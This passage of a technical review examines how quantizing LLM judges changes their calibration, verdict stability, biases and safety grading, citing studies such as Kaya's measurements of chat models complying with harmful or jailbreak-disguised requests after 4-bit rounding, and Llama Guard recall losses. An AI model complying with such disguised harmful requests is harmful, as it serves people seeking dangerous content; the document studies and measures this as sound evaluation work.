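The studies agree that quantization changes confidence but disagree on whether it worsens calibration. Part of the disagreement comes from how the models' confidence compared with their accuracy before quantization. Suppose quantization lowers a model's confidence by 5 points and leaves its accuracy at 80%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 5 if the model's confidence was originally 90%, but grows from 10 points to 15 if it was 70%.

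Quantization can lower or raise a judge's confidence. The only direct evidence comes from Shewale and colleagues, who quantized reward models to 4 bits and found that margins shrank in some copies and grew in others. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new quantized judge will be less confident or worse calibrated than the original.

### Fitting the temperature again

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for a model that is too confident or not confident enough. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which lowers the model's confidence if T is above 1 and raises it if T is below 1. The evaluator chooses T by trying different values on labelled items and keeping the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall.

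A temperature fitted on the original judge may be wrong for its quantized copy. Suppose the original has a margin of 4 on a typical item, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but is right on only 88% of such items. A temperature of 2 reduces the margin to 2 and the confidence to the correct 0.88. If quantization shrinks the margin to 3 without changing the verdicts, the old temperature reduces it to 1.5. The copy's confidence is then 0.82 instead of 0.88, which a new temperature of 1.5 corrects.

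Rasmussen and Qin fitted a temperature to each copy using summed scores. BioMistral's temperature fell from 1.67 at 16 bits to 1.44 at 4 bits with one prompt, and from 1.44 to 1.25 with the other. This is consistent with quantization making the model slightly less confident. But each drop is a single step on the grid of values the researchers tried, and they fitted each temperature to only 200 examples.

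Temperature scaling had a much larger effect than quantization, lowering the calibration error in all 12 configurations they tested. With one prompt, Mistral-Instruct's error fell from 0.307 to 0.073 at 16 bits and from 0.309 to 0.081 at 4 bits. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern. After they fitted a temperature to each 4-bit copy, its average error was 0.05 to 0.10 lower than that of the uncorrected original. For these models, existing overconfidence contributed more to calibration error than quantization did.

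Temperature scaling can't restore a verdict that quantization has reversed, because it leaves the order of the logits unchanged. Yang and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, which can change the top answer. These raised average accuracy from 68% to about 70%, but lowered agreement with the original model from 82% to 77–78%. They might therefore suit an evaluator who wants correct verdicts, but probably not one who needs scores comparable with last year's.

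Other corrections are just as specific to one judge. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a small labelled set to convert each of a judge's raw scores to the human rating at the same position in the distribution. For example, if people give the top fifth of answers at least 4 and the judge gives its top fifth at least 4.5, the method converts 4.5 to 4. If the quantized copy's top fifth starts at 4.3, the old conversion will score those answers too low.

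### Choosing the quantization sample to preserve confidence

Yang and colleagues mainly studied how to limit the damage in advance. The "calibration data" in their title is the sample GPTQ uses to quantize the model. They filled three quarters of it with items on which the original model was nearly undecided, and the rest with general material.

The test used SQuAD2, where the model had to decide whether a passage contained the answer to a question. Copies made with ordinary Wikipedia text agreed with the original on 74% of items, compared with 85% for copies made with the mixed sample. Without Llama-3.2-1B, the least stable of the eight models, agreement for the mixed-sample copies rises to 94%.

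The mixed sample didn't help on every task. On six datasets where every question had an answer, copies made with it agreed with the original on 82% of items, compared with 86% for NF4, which needs no sample. A sample of borderline grading items might help a judge the way the mixed sample helped on SQuAD2, but Yang and colleagues didn't test judges.

### Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

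A cascade uses a cheap judge for most items and sends an item to a stronger judge only when the cheap judge's confidence is below a threshold. A quantized model is a natural choice for the cheap judge because it costs less to run.

The threshold needs labelled data because a judge's raw confidence is often too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with human preferences on 72% of pairs from one benchmark, with a calibration error of 0.217. Their method starts from a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it uses the labelled items to calculate how often the judge might plausibly disagree with people, and it stops before this rate passes a chosen limit.

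In a test on summaries with 500 labelled items, the goal was for accepted verdicts to agree with people at least 90% of the time. The cascade with fitted thresholds met this goal in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with 42.0% for accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.9. The cascade left 44% of the items without a verdict because none of its judges was confident enough.

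This guarantee covers only the judges used to fit the thresholds. If quantization changes a judge's margins, the old threshold selects different items. The next table applies a threshold of 0.90 to the margin changes that Shewale and colleagues found, treating each margin as the difference between two logits.

| Change in margins | Confidence the original needed for the copy to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|
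| Shrink by 41% (Qwen3-0.6B, round-to-nearest) | 0.98 |
| Shrink by 3% (Qwen3-8B, round-to-nearest) | 0.91 |
| Grow by 5% (Qwen3-8B, NF4) | 0.89 |

The threshold hardly changes for the 8B model, but with the 0.6B model the cascade would escalate every item on which the original model's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98.

Shrinking margins mainly raise the cost of escalation. Suppose the original judge escalates items when its confidence is below 0.90, which happens on 300 of 1,000 items, and its confidence is between 0.90 and 0.94 on another 150. If quantization shrinks every margin by 20%, the quantized judge reaches the same verdicts but escalates those 150 items too, so the bill for the stronger judge rises by half.

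Growing margins reduce the cascade's accuracy instead. If every margin grows by 20%, the quantized copy accepts verdicts on which the original's confidence was as low as 0.86. If this adds 100 accepted verdicts and 88% of them are right, the cascade lets through 12 errors, whereas a stronger judge with 95% accuracy would have made 5.

A cascade catches most of the verdicts that quantization reverses, because most of them were near-ties and remain so. If a margin of 0.3 becomes −0.2, the quantized judge's confidence in its new verdict is 0.55, so the cascade escalates the item. To avoid escalation at a confidence threshold of 0.90, a reversed verdict would need a margin of at least 2.2 on the wrong side.

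*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when reversing the order of the two answers instead of quantizing the judge. It tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns only label probabilities, on 1,850 pairs. The reversal changed 95 verdicts, but JEV's confidence was 0.9 or higher on only 3 of them. High confidence would be a weaker safeguard against changed verdicts for a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict, because such a judge can reach a different verdict with high confidence. It would also be weaker for models such as Qwen2.5-3B, which reversed some verdicts with wide margins after quantization.

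A cascade's savings depend on the items. With JEV in the first stage and GPT-6 in the second, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets it matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

Escalation also does little good when both judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades starting with JEV often cut costs by more than half but added little accuracy beyond the best single judge. This limit would be especially relevant if an evaluator used a quantized judge first and then escalated to the original model, because the original could reverse many of the changes caused by rounding but would repeat its own mistakes.

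Setting a new threshold doesn't require many labels. Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing one from about 100 labelled items. Using the cascade's estimated accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy, while using a cautious lower bound on that accuracy reduced the risk to about 5%.

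## Is the change random, or does it favour some answers over others?

Random changes to a judge's verdicts largely cancel out in an average over many answers, but changes mostly in one direction don't. If quantization causes only random changes, a steady average score is good evidence that the quantized judge can replace the original. If it also makes the judge favour certain answers, testing on more answers won't remove the error.

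With 10,000 answers and 3% churn, 300 verdicts change. If the changes are random, they typically move the unsafe rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. But if 200 verdicts go from "safe" to "unsafe" and 100 go the other way, the rate rises by 1 point. The rise would also be 1 point on a test ten times as large if the proportions were the same.

Even a change that favours some answers over others can leave the average score unchanged. Suppose a quantized judge scores long answers 2 points higher than the original did and short answers 2 points lower. With equal numbers of each, the average stays the same, but a subject model that writes long answers gains 4 points relative to one that writes short answers.

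### Judge biases and how to measure them

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish a judge's biases from its errors. A judge is biased if something unrelated to the quality of the answers systematically changes its verdicts, whereas overlooking a factual mistake is an error. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three biases: favouring an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) extended the list to twelve in a benchmark called CALM. The benchmark's basic test changes one irrelevant feature of the prompt and checks whether the verdict changes.

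To measure position bias, an evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), Shaik, Villuri and Doboli tested four 16-bit judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. This count doesn't show which position a judge favours, so *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the two positions separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs after a swap. In both orders, it chose the second answer shown on 794 of these pairs and the first on one. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Shi, Ma and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers, so a comparison of two judges should use the same pairs.

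Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer may be more complete. One solution is to pad an answer with text that adds no information. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a separate study with the same title as Shi's, found that most of its judges favoured longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

Family bias is a judge's preference for answers from its own model family, including its own. Again the evaluator has to allow for quality, since a strong model may deserve the high scores it gives itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each of eight judges ranked its own medical answers with how the rest of the panel ranked them. On average, the judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the rest of the panel did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards answers from the same family, using a regression that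 adjusts for each judge's strictness and each subject model's quality.

Quantization could plausibly change a judge's preference for its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability the judge assigns to each answer's text, because earlier studies linked self-preference to familiar text. Quantization changes those probabilities, but nobody appears to have tested whether it also changes the preference.

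To measure social-group bias, an evaluator adds a note to one answer saying that its author belongs to a group such as women or refugees. Any note might affect the judge's score, so the test also needs a neutral note for comparison, such as one saying that the author is a software engineer.

### Counting changed verdicts beyond chance

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff extended CALM's method to separate bias from ordinary inconsistency. They sent each original prompt to the judge twice, and sent a version with an irrelevant cue once. The excess is

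excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by a plain repeat.

If a cue changes 15% of verdicts and a repeat changes 4%, the excess is 11 points. Lukassen and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether an excess could be due to chance. If the cue has no effect, the prompt that contains it is just another repeat, so the test randomly reassigns which verdict counts as the repeat and which as the response to the cue. It does this 10,000 times and records how often the excess is at least as large as the observed one. They also required the excess to be large enough to matter, and called a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess was above 5 points.

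Lukassen and colleagues placed most cues on the better answer in some prompts and on the worse one in others. Padding might make an answer look thorough or long-winded, and a judge that penalizes padding makes a mistake only when the better answer is padded. The excess alone doesn't show whether a judge favours or penalizes a cue. For judges that return probabilities, they also measured whether the cue raised or lowered the probability of the answer containing it.

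One study covered seven text-generating judges and eight decision models, which return only probabilities. Every decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen3-8B had the highest consistency across repeated runs (0.992) but was also among the most position-biased judges. A quantized judge that gives stable verdicts could likewise have acquired a new bias.

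### Direct evidence from persuasive wrong answers

No published study appears to have measured position, length, family or social-group bias in the same judge before and after quantization. In the closest study, Shewale and colleagues tested whether quantization makes judges easier to mislead. They used 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. The table covers 3,780 comparisons between a correct solution and a wrong one.

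| Judge and 4-bit method | Preferred the wrong solution, 16-bit | Preferred the wrong solution, 4-bit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 73 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, round-to-nearest | 4.9% | 5.4% | 64 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B, NF4 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 61 | 125 |
| Mistral-7B, round-to-nearest | 10.7% | 8.8% | 66 | 140 |

Quantization made Qwen slightly easier to mislead and Mistral harder to mislead. Qwen's result is weaker evidence of a directional change, because about 95% of its original verdicts were right, so random errors would mostly turn right verdicts into wrong ones. Mistral was originally right 89% of the time, so random errors should have mostly done the same to its verdicts. Instead, twice as many changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which random error alone is unlikely to explain.

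NF4 quantization also had mixed effects on reward models. It made the smaller Skywork models easier to mislead but made two models from the GRM family harder to mislead.

These tests can't show whether position bias changed, because Shewale and colleagues averaged each text-generating judge's margins over both answer orders. They also didn't vary an answer's length or stated author separately from its correctness.

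### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would give the original judge and its quantized copy the same pairs of answers. Both would judge each pair in both orders, with and without padding, and with and without a note about the author. Both would also repeat some of the original prompts. The researcher would then calculate each judge's excess for each cue and subtract one from the other.

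Suppose padding changes 15% of the original judge's verdicts and repeating the judgment changes 4%, while the figures for the quantized copy are 20% and 6%. The gap between padding and repetition rises from 11 to 14 points. Of the 5-point increase in verdicts changed by padding, 2 points are extra inconsistency and 3 are greater sensitivity to padding. Lukassen and colleagues' permutation test, which randomly swaps the two judges' verdicts within each item, can show whether such a difference between them is significant.

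Family bias would be easier to study here than usual, because the original judge and its quantized copy score the same answers. If the original scores its own family's answers 0.3 points higher on average than other answers, some of that gap may reflect real quality. If the copy scores them 0.5 points higher, answer quality can't explain the increase. The researcher would still have to check whether the copy spreads all its scores more widely, since that would enlarge every gap.

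The same data could show whether the changed verdicts affect a ranking more than random ones would. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used a similar test. It simulated judges that disagreed with human votes as often as five real judges did, but on randomly chosen items. The real judges' rankings of nine systems agreed with the human ranking about as well as the simulated judges' rankings did. For a quantized judge, the researcher would assign the same number of changed verdicts at random across the subject models, repeat this many times, and check whether the quantized judge's actual ranking is unusual among the simulated ones.

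### Position preferences in small quantized models

There is indirect evidence on position from models that answer multiple-choice questions. *Bits or permutations?* showed each question in several orders, so that every option appeared equally often as A, B, C and D. It then measured how unevenly the models chose the four letters:

skew = ½ × Σ |share of answers on a letter − 0.25|.

Qwen3-0.6B's skew towards some letters rose from 0.15 at 16 bits to 0.53 at 4 bits. A skew of 0.15 could mean that a model picks one letter 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, while 0.53 could mean that it picks one letter 78% of the time and splits the rest evenly. Qwen3-1.7B's skew rose only from 0.07 to 0.12 at 4 bits. At 8 bits, neither model's skew changed by more than 0.02.

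The smaller model's accuracy also fell at 4 bits, from 49% to 35%. When a model can hardly tell which option is right, even a slight preference for one letter can decide many answers. A judge that chooses between "A" and "B" could have the same problem when the two answers are close in quality.

The experiment doesn't establish that rounding itself favours certain letters. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights gave the smaller model a skew of 0.15 in one trial and 0.37 in another. For the larger model, a single trial gave 0.19, more than rounding produced.

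### Two shifts in opposite directions

The most thorough test of whether quantization changes answers randomly or in one direction concerns refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Kaya quantized three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests in two settings. The first used 562 requests, and the model had to continue a reply that already began by complying. The second used 400 requests disguised to get around safety training, and the model wrote the whole reply.

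The next table gives the results in percentage points, and a positive shift means more compliance. The same judge labelled every reply, so churn here is the share of requests whose label changed when Kaya quantized the model that wrote the replies.

| Model | Churn, 8-bit | Shift, 8-bit | Churn, 4-bit | Shift, 4-bit | Shift on disguised requests, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | −2.3 |
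| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Labels can change often without consistently favouring some answers over others. In the 8-bit copies, up to a tenth of the labels changed, but no net shift was significant. Software noise can't explain these changes, because rerunning two of the 16-bit models produced exactly the same text. Kaya attributes them to rounding, which changed early words in some replies.

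At 4 bits, only two shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests, and they went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer disguised requests. For the 4-bit Llama, 104 labels changed in the test of continuing harmful replies, but the changes cancelled out and the rate stayed the same. On disguised requests, 67 of its labels changed, 54 of them towards less compliance.

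In an exploratory comparison, the Llama copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same disguised style, so better recognition of harm doesn't fully explain the change.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. The 4-bit weights equal the original weights plus a rounding error. For each model, Kaya replaced this error with six random errors of equal size, three made by shuffling the real error and three by drawing new random numbers. The six versions shifted compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average differed significantly from zero.

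Kaya also scaled the real error up and down, and reversed its sign.

| Multiple of the real rounding error | Shift, Qwen2.5-3B | Shift, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| ½ | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| 1 (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 2 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effect grew almost in proportion to the rounding error, and reversing the error changed the sign of the estimates. The models with reversed error didn't differ significantly from the originals, but they clearly differed from the 4-bit copies. This is good evidence that the particular rounding error determined the direction of each shift. At half the real error, Llama predicted text almost as well as before but complied 5.8 points less often, so a perplexity test would probably have missed the change.

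The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8, nearly half the real shift. Any error with a similar mix of values might therefore cause some of Llama's shift, but three shuffled versions are too few to be sure.

An evaluator who uses a single quantized copy still gets that copy's shift in scores, even when the average shift across random errors is near zero. Nobody could have predicted which way each 4-bit copy would shift, but each copy's rounding error is fixed, so testing more requests measures the shift more precisely without reducing it.

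The shift also depended on the quantization method. AWQ produced a similar shift in Qwen (+4.8 points) but not in Llama (+1.0). The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift either model, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, left Qwen almost unchanged in the first setting but lowered Llama's compliance with disguised requests by 16.0 points.

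### A 4-bit judge that missed harmful replies

Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit quantized copy of Qwen2.5-14B. In the first setting, it labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya's own labels, weighted to represent all the replies, gave an estimate of 38.3%. When the judge labelled a reply harmful, Kaya usually agreed.

Truncated replies and differing standards for harm could explain at least part of the gap. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached that limit. Many of these opened like a refusal, began to comply and then broke off. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to provide what was requested, but the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. Kaya and the judge disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies, compared with 12.9% of the complete ones. A 16-bit judge might have applied the same strict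 standard, but Kaya didn't run one, so the experiment can't show how much, if at all, quantization contributed.

The size of the measured shift depended on the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 6.2 points with the 4-bit judge, 11.0 with Llama Guard and 19.4 with the human labels, though this last estimate had a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. All three shifts were in the same direction.

### How biased answers change as bits fall

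Hua and colleagues found that changes in social bias can cancel out in the overall score. *QuantiBias* tests whether they still do at much lower precision. In one of its tests, a model continues an article that opens with a stereotype. An unquantized Claude model then labels the text, for example as an endorsement or a rebuttal of the stereotype. Declining to continue counts as a rebuttal. The table gives changes from the 16-bit model in percentage points.

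| Model | Bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.5 to 4.3 | −1.1 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.8 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.3 | −53.7 | +0.3 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.1 | −28.4 | +20.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.5 to 4.0 | −0.9 to +4.4 | −1.5 to +1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.2 | −27.6 | +16.9 |

Little changed down to 4 bits, but rebuttals fell sharply in every copy at 2.8 bits or below. The two smallest Qwen copies often repeated the opening of the article instead, in 26% and 53% of their answers. Bonsai and Gemma kept writing, but endorsed the stereotype more often. When Gemini was used as a second judge, the rise in endorsements was similar for Bonsai but only 5.0 points for Gemma. Bonsai is a special case because its developer trained it from Qwen3.6-27B to work at 1 bit instead of only rounding the weights.

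Broken output can also make a judge report a bias that isn't there. Claude at first labelled 134 of the repeated openings as endorsements, although the stereotype came from the prompt, while Gemini labelled none as endorsements. The final figures count repetitions separately.

The stable 4-bit results in *QuantiBias* are consistent with the shifts Kaya found. The *QuantiBias* models were seven to ten times larger than Kaya's, and their llama.cpp formats kept some sensitive weights at higher precision. Kaya's 4-bit llama.cpp copies also showed no significant shift.

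The evidence from smaller models is less reassuring, even at 8 bits. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that one 8-bit method lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by only 0.4 points but its rate of biased answers by 15.1 points. A fall like this can occur because the model declines to answer more often, not because it has become fairer. Across the models tested, neither size nor quantization method alone determined the direction of change.

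Quantization can also strengthen a preference a model already has. In the most extreme case reported in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026), Qwen3-8B named Tesla in 13 of 20 answers to a question about car brands at 16 bits and in all 20 at 4 bits. The average effect was much smaller, and the study found no effect in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

### Why each copy needs its own measurement

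These results give no general rule for which way a quantized judge will shift. NF4 had opposite effects on two judges of the same size, and different 4-bit methods had different effects on the same chat model. An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction for each quantized copy, including any requantized with new settings.

The direction of the shift can also depend on the material being graded. Kaya's Llama copy shifted on one set of requests and not on the other. Shewale and colleagues found that the average change in a reward model's margins on RewardBench didn't reliably predict whether persuasive wrong answers would mislead it more often. An evaluator who measures the shift on short chat replies would need to measure it again before using the judge on long reports or agent transcripts.

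Eight-bit copies are the safer choice where memory allows. None of the 8-bit copies Kaya tested shifted significantly after correction, so an 8-bit copy is also a useful comparison in an audit. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) similarly found that a preference a model had acquired in training shifted at 4 bits but not at 8. The SmolLM2 result is still a reason to test small 8-bit judges.

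Overall averages can hide a bias like the one towards long answers in the opening example, so an evaluator has to compare the two judges' scores separately for long and short answers, for each answer position and for each family of subject models.

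## What happens when the judge is grading safety

If quantization makes a judge flag fewer replies as harmful, its recall falls and it misses more harm, whereas flagging more raises its false positive rate. Most of the direct evidence on quantized safety judges comes from the companies that made the quantized copies. It shows small average losses, usually smaller at 8 bits than at 4. Whether a small loss is acceptable depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts.

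### Llama Guard 4 at 4 and 8 bits

The broadest direct test covers Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety judge. Red Hat AI published a 4-bit copy, Llama-Guard-4-12B-quantized.w4a16, made with GPTQ and a quantization sample of 1,024 conversations. The copy's model card compares it with the original on 39 public datasets. Two more cards give the same comparison for Red Hat AI's 8-bit integer copy, also made with GPTQ, and its FP8 copy, made without a sample.

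| | Original | 4-bit (W4A16) | 8-bit integer (W8A8) | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.673 |
| Mean recall | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Datasets where recall fell | – | 28 | 22 | 11 |
| Datasets where recall rose | – | 8 | 10 | 19 |
| Datasets where recall stayed the same | – | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Recall on a set of stereotypes | 0.419 | 0.370 | 0.424 | 0.430 |

The 4-bit copy's mean recall fell by only 0.8 points, but 28 of the 36 individual changes were decreases. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 800 tries. The largest decrease was on stereotypes, where the copy missed 63% of the harmful items and the original missed 58%.

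A fall in recall can have two causes. The copy may have become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, or it may simply flag less of everything. In the second case precision should rise, because the copy also raises fewer false alarms. The cards don't report precision, but one can calculate it from F1 and recall:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

The table applies this formula to three datasets that contain both harmful and harmless items.

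| Precision | Original | 4-bit | 8-bit integer | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| Toxic Chat | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.360 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.693 | 0.688 |

On all three, the 4-bit copy's precision rose slightly and its recall fell, as one would expect from a judge that flags less. The FP8 copy shows some signs of the opposite. Its recall rose on 19 datasets and fell on 11, and its precision was lower on Toxic Chat and OpenAI Moderation.

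The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that 4-bit rounding makes the judge more lenient. Some of the changes involve very few items. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, and the figures imply that the 4-bit copy caught 153 harmful prompts instead of 156 and raised 15 false alarms instead of 18. The 39 datasets also aren't fully independent, since some come in two versions or contain similar requests. The cards give no error bars, list of changed verdicts or repeat run of the original, so readers can't tell how much of the change is noise.

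The datasets also limit what the test can show about false alarms. On more than half of them, the original model's F1 exactly matches the value its recall would give with no false alarms, probably because those sets contain only harmful items. A judge that flags fewer items can only score lower on such a set.

If a quantized judge merely flags fewer items, an evaluator can restore the lost recall by lowering the probability at which the judge labels an item "unsafe". If the judge has become worse at telling safe items from unsafe ones, a lower threshold would restore recall only by adding false alarms.

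### Earlier copies of Llama Guard

Meta tested an 8-bit copy of Llama Guard 3, an older judge with 8 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls the effect of quantization "negligible". The fuller table in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card covers six settings, three in which the judge labels a user's prompt and three in which it labels a model's response.

| Setting | Recall, original | Recall, 8-bit | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, 8-bit |
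|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, English | 94.3% | 93.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Prompts, multilingual | 89.9% | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Prompts, tool use | 95.8% | 94.6% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| Responses, English | 93.1% | 92.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Responses, multilingual | 80.5% | 78.5% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Responses, tool use | 88.4% | 86.5% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Recall fell in all six settings, and the false positive rate fell in four. This looks similar to the pattern in the 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 4, although the precision, model and quantization software all differ. "Negligible" fairly describes the English results, but the share of harmful multilingual responses that the judge missed rose by about a tenth, from 19.5% to 21.5%. Meta used its own test data and gave no error bars.

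Meta released a 4-bit safety judge small enough for a phone. *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes shrinking a 2.8 GB judge to 440 MB. In English, the smaller judge had an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.899 for the larger version, and a false positive rate of 8.4%, compared with 9.0%.

This is good evidence that a 4-bit judge can work well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. Fedorov and colleagues also removed four of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the rest and cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to 20. They used quantization-aware training and trained the small judge to imitate a larger Llama Guard. The imitation alone raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary training. Any of these steps could have offset a loss from rounding or caused another loss.

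The results in the eight other languages were more mixed. F1 stayed the same or improved in four (the paper's text says five). The false positive rate rose in six, including from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6.0% to 13.5% in German. Both measures improved slightly in English, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed these increases.

### Other quantized safety judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) provides an independent check. Gao ran a 4-bit copy of the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter judge, on 596 replies for which the benchmark's developers had stored the classifier's original verdicts. The copy gave the same verdict on 98.7% of them, so churn was about 1.3%, or eight replies, including any changes caused by different software or hardware.

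Eight verdicts changed, and Gao doesn't report in which direction. The test set has about 270 harmful replies, so even if all eight changes were new misses, recall would have fallen by only about 3 points.

The choice of judge made a far larger difference. Against human labels, the 4-bit HarmBench classifier had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%. Three general-purpose models, also at 4 bits, had recalls of 5.9%, 17.4% and 64.8% on the same replies. Gao didn't tune the prompts for these three models or run them at 16 bits, so the prompts or quantization could account for some of the shortfall. Kaya's 4-bit judge missed many replies that Kaya labelled harmful, but it also had no 16-bit version for comparison.

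The model card *Qwen3Guard Stream 4B bnb fp4* reports a small community test on 200 items, which found no loss in two 4-bit copies of a safety judge. The original and the AWQ copy both had 77.0% recall and 90.7% precision. The FP4 copy had 78.6% recall, a difference of about two items, which the card attributes to noise.

### Whether quantized models still recognize danger

Every safety judge needs to be able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for this ability by examining each model's internal state just before it began to reply. The evidence is indirect, because none of the models was grading anything.

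At each layer, the researchers took the 100 tokens that the model was closest to using later in its reply and counted how many were on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They did this for 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden request has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

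| Model | Score at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | +0.001 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL (extra safety training) | 0.976 | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | +0.001 | −0.041 |
| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 0.593 | +0.011 | +0.086 |

Quantizing the weights to 8 bits changed almost nothing. At 4 bits, only the smallest model clearly got worse, which is consistent with the direct tests of small graders. The model in the last row improved, possibly because rounding erased part of the precise edit that had removed its refusals.

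In the 4-bit copies of the three ordinary Qwen3 models, words of compliance such as "sure" and "step" also became relatively more common on forbidden requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that quantization harms a model's handling of compliance more than its recognition of danger. That damage would matter less in a judge, which needs to recognize harm but doesn't need to refuse anything. But none of the three models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, so the internal change didn't show in their behaviour.

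The forbidden requests were also easy to classify, and quantization mostly changes verdicts on borderline items. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that quantization affected models' behaviour more on a test of deception, which includes morally ambiguous cases, than on a test of refusing severe violations. The paper suggests this is likely because the deception cases are subtler, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

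### How small errors change a reported harm rate

Suppose a subject model writes 1,000 replies, of which 5% are harmful. The original judge has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 40 of the 50 harmful replies and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 harmless ones, so it reports a harm rate of 5.9%. In general,

reported rate = recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h),

where h is the true harm rate. The next table shows what happens if a quantized copy has slightly different error rates.

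| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (recall 0.80, false positives 2%) | 40 | 10 | 19 | 5.90% |
| Copy with recall 0.75 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 19 | 5.65% |
| Copy with false positives at 3% | 40 | 10 | 28.5 | 6.85% |

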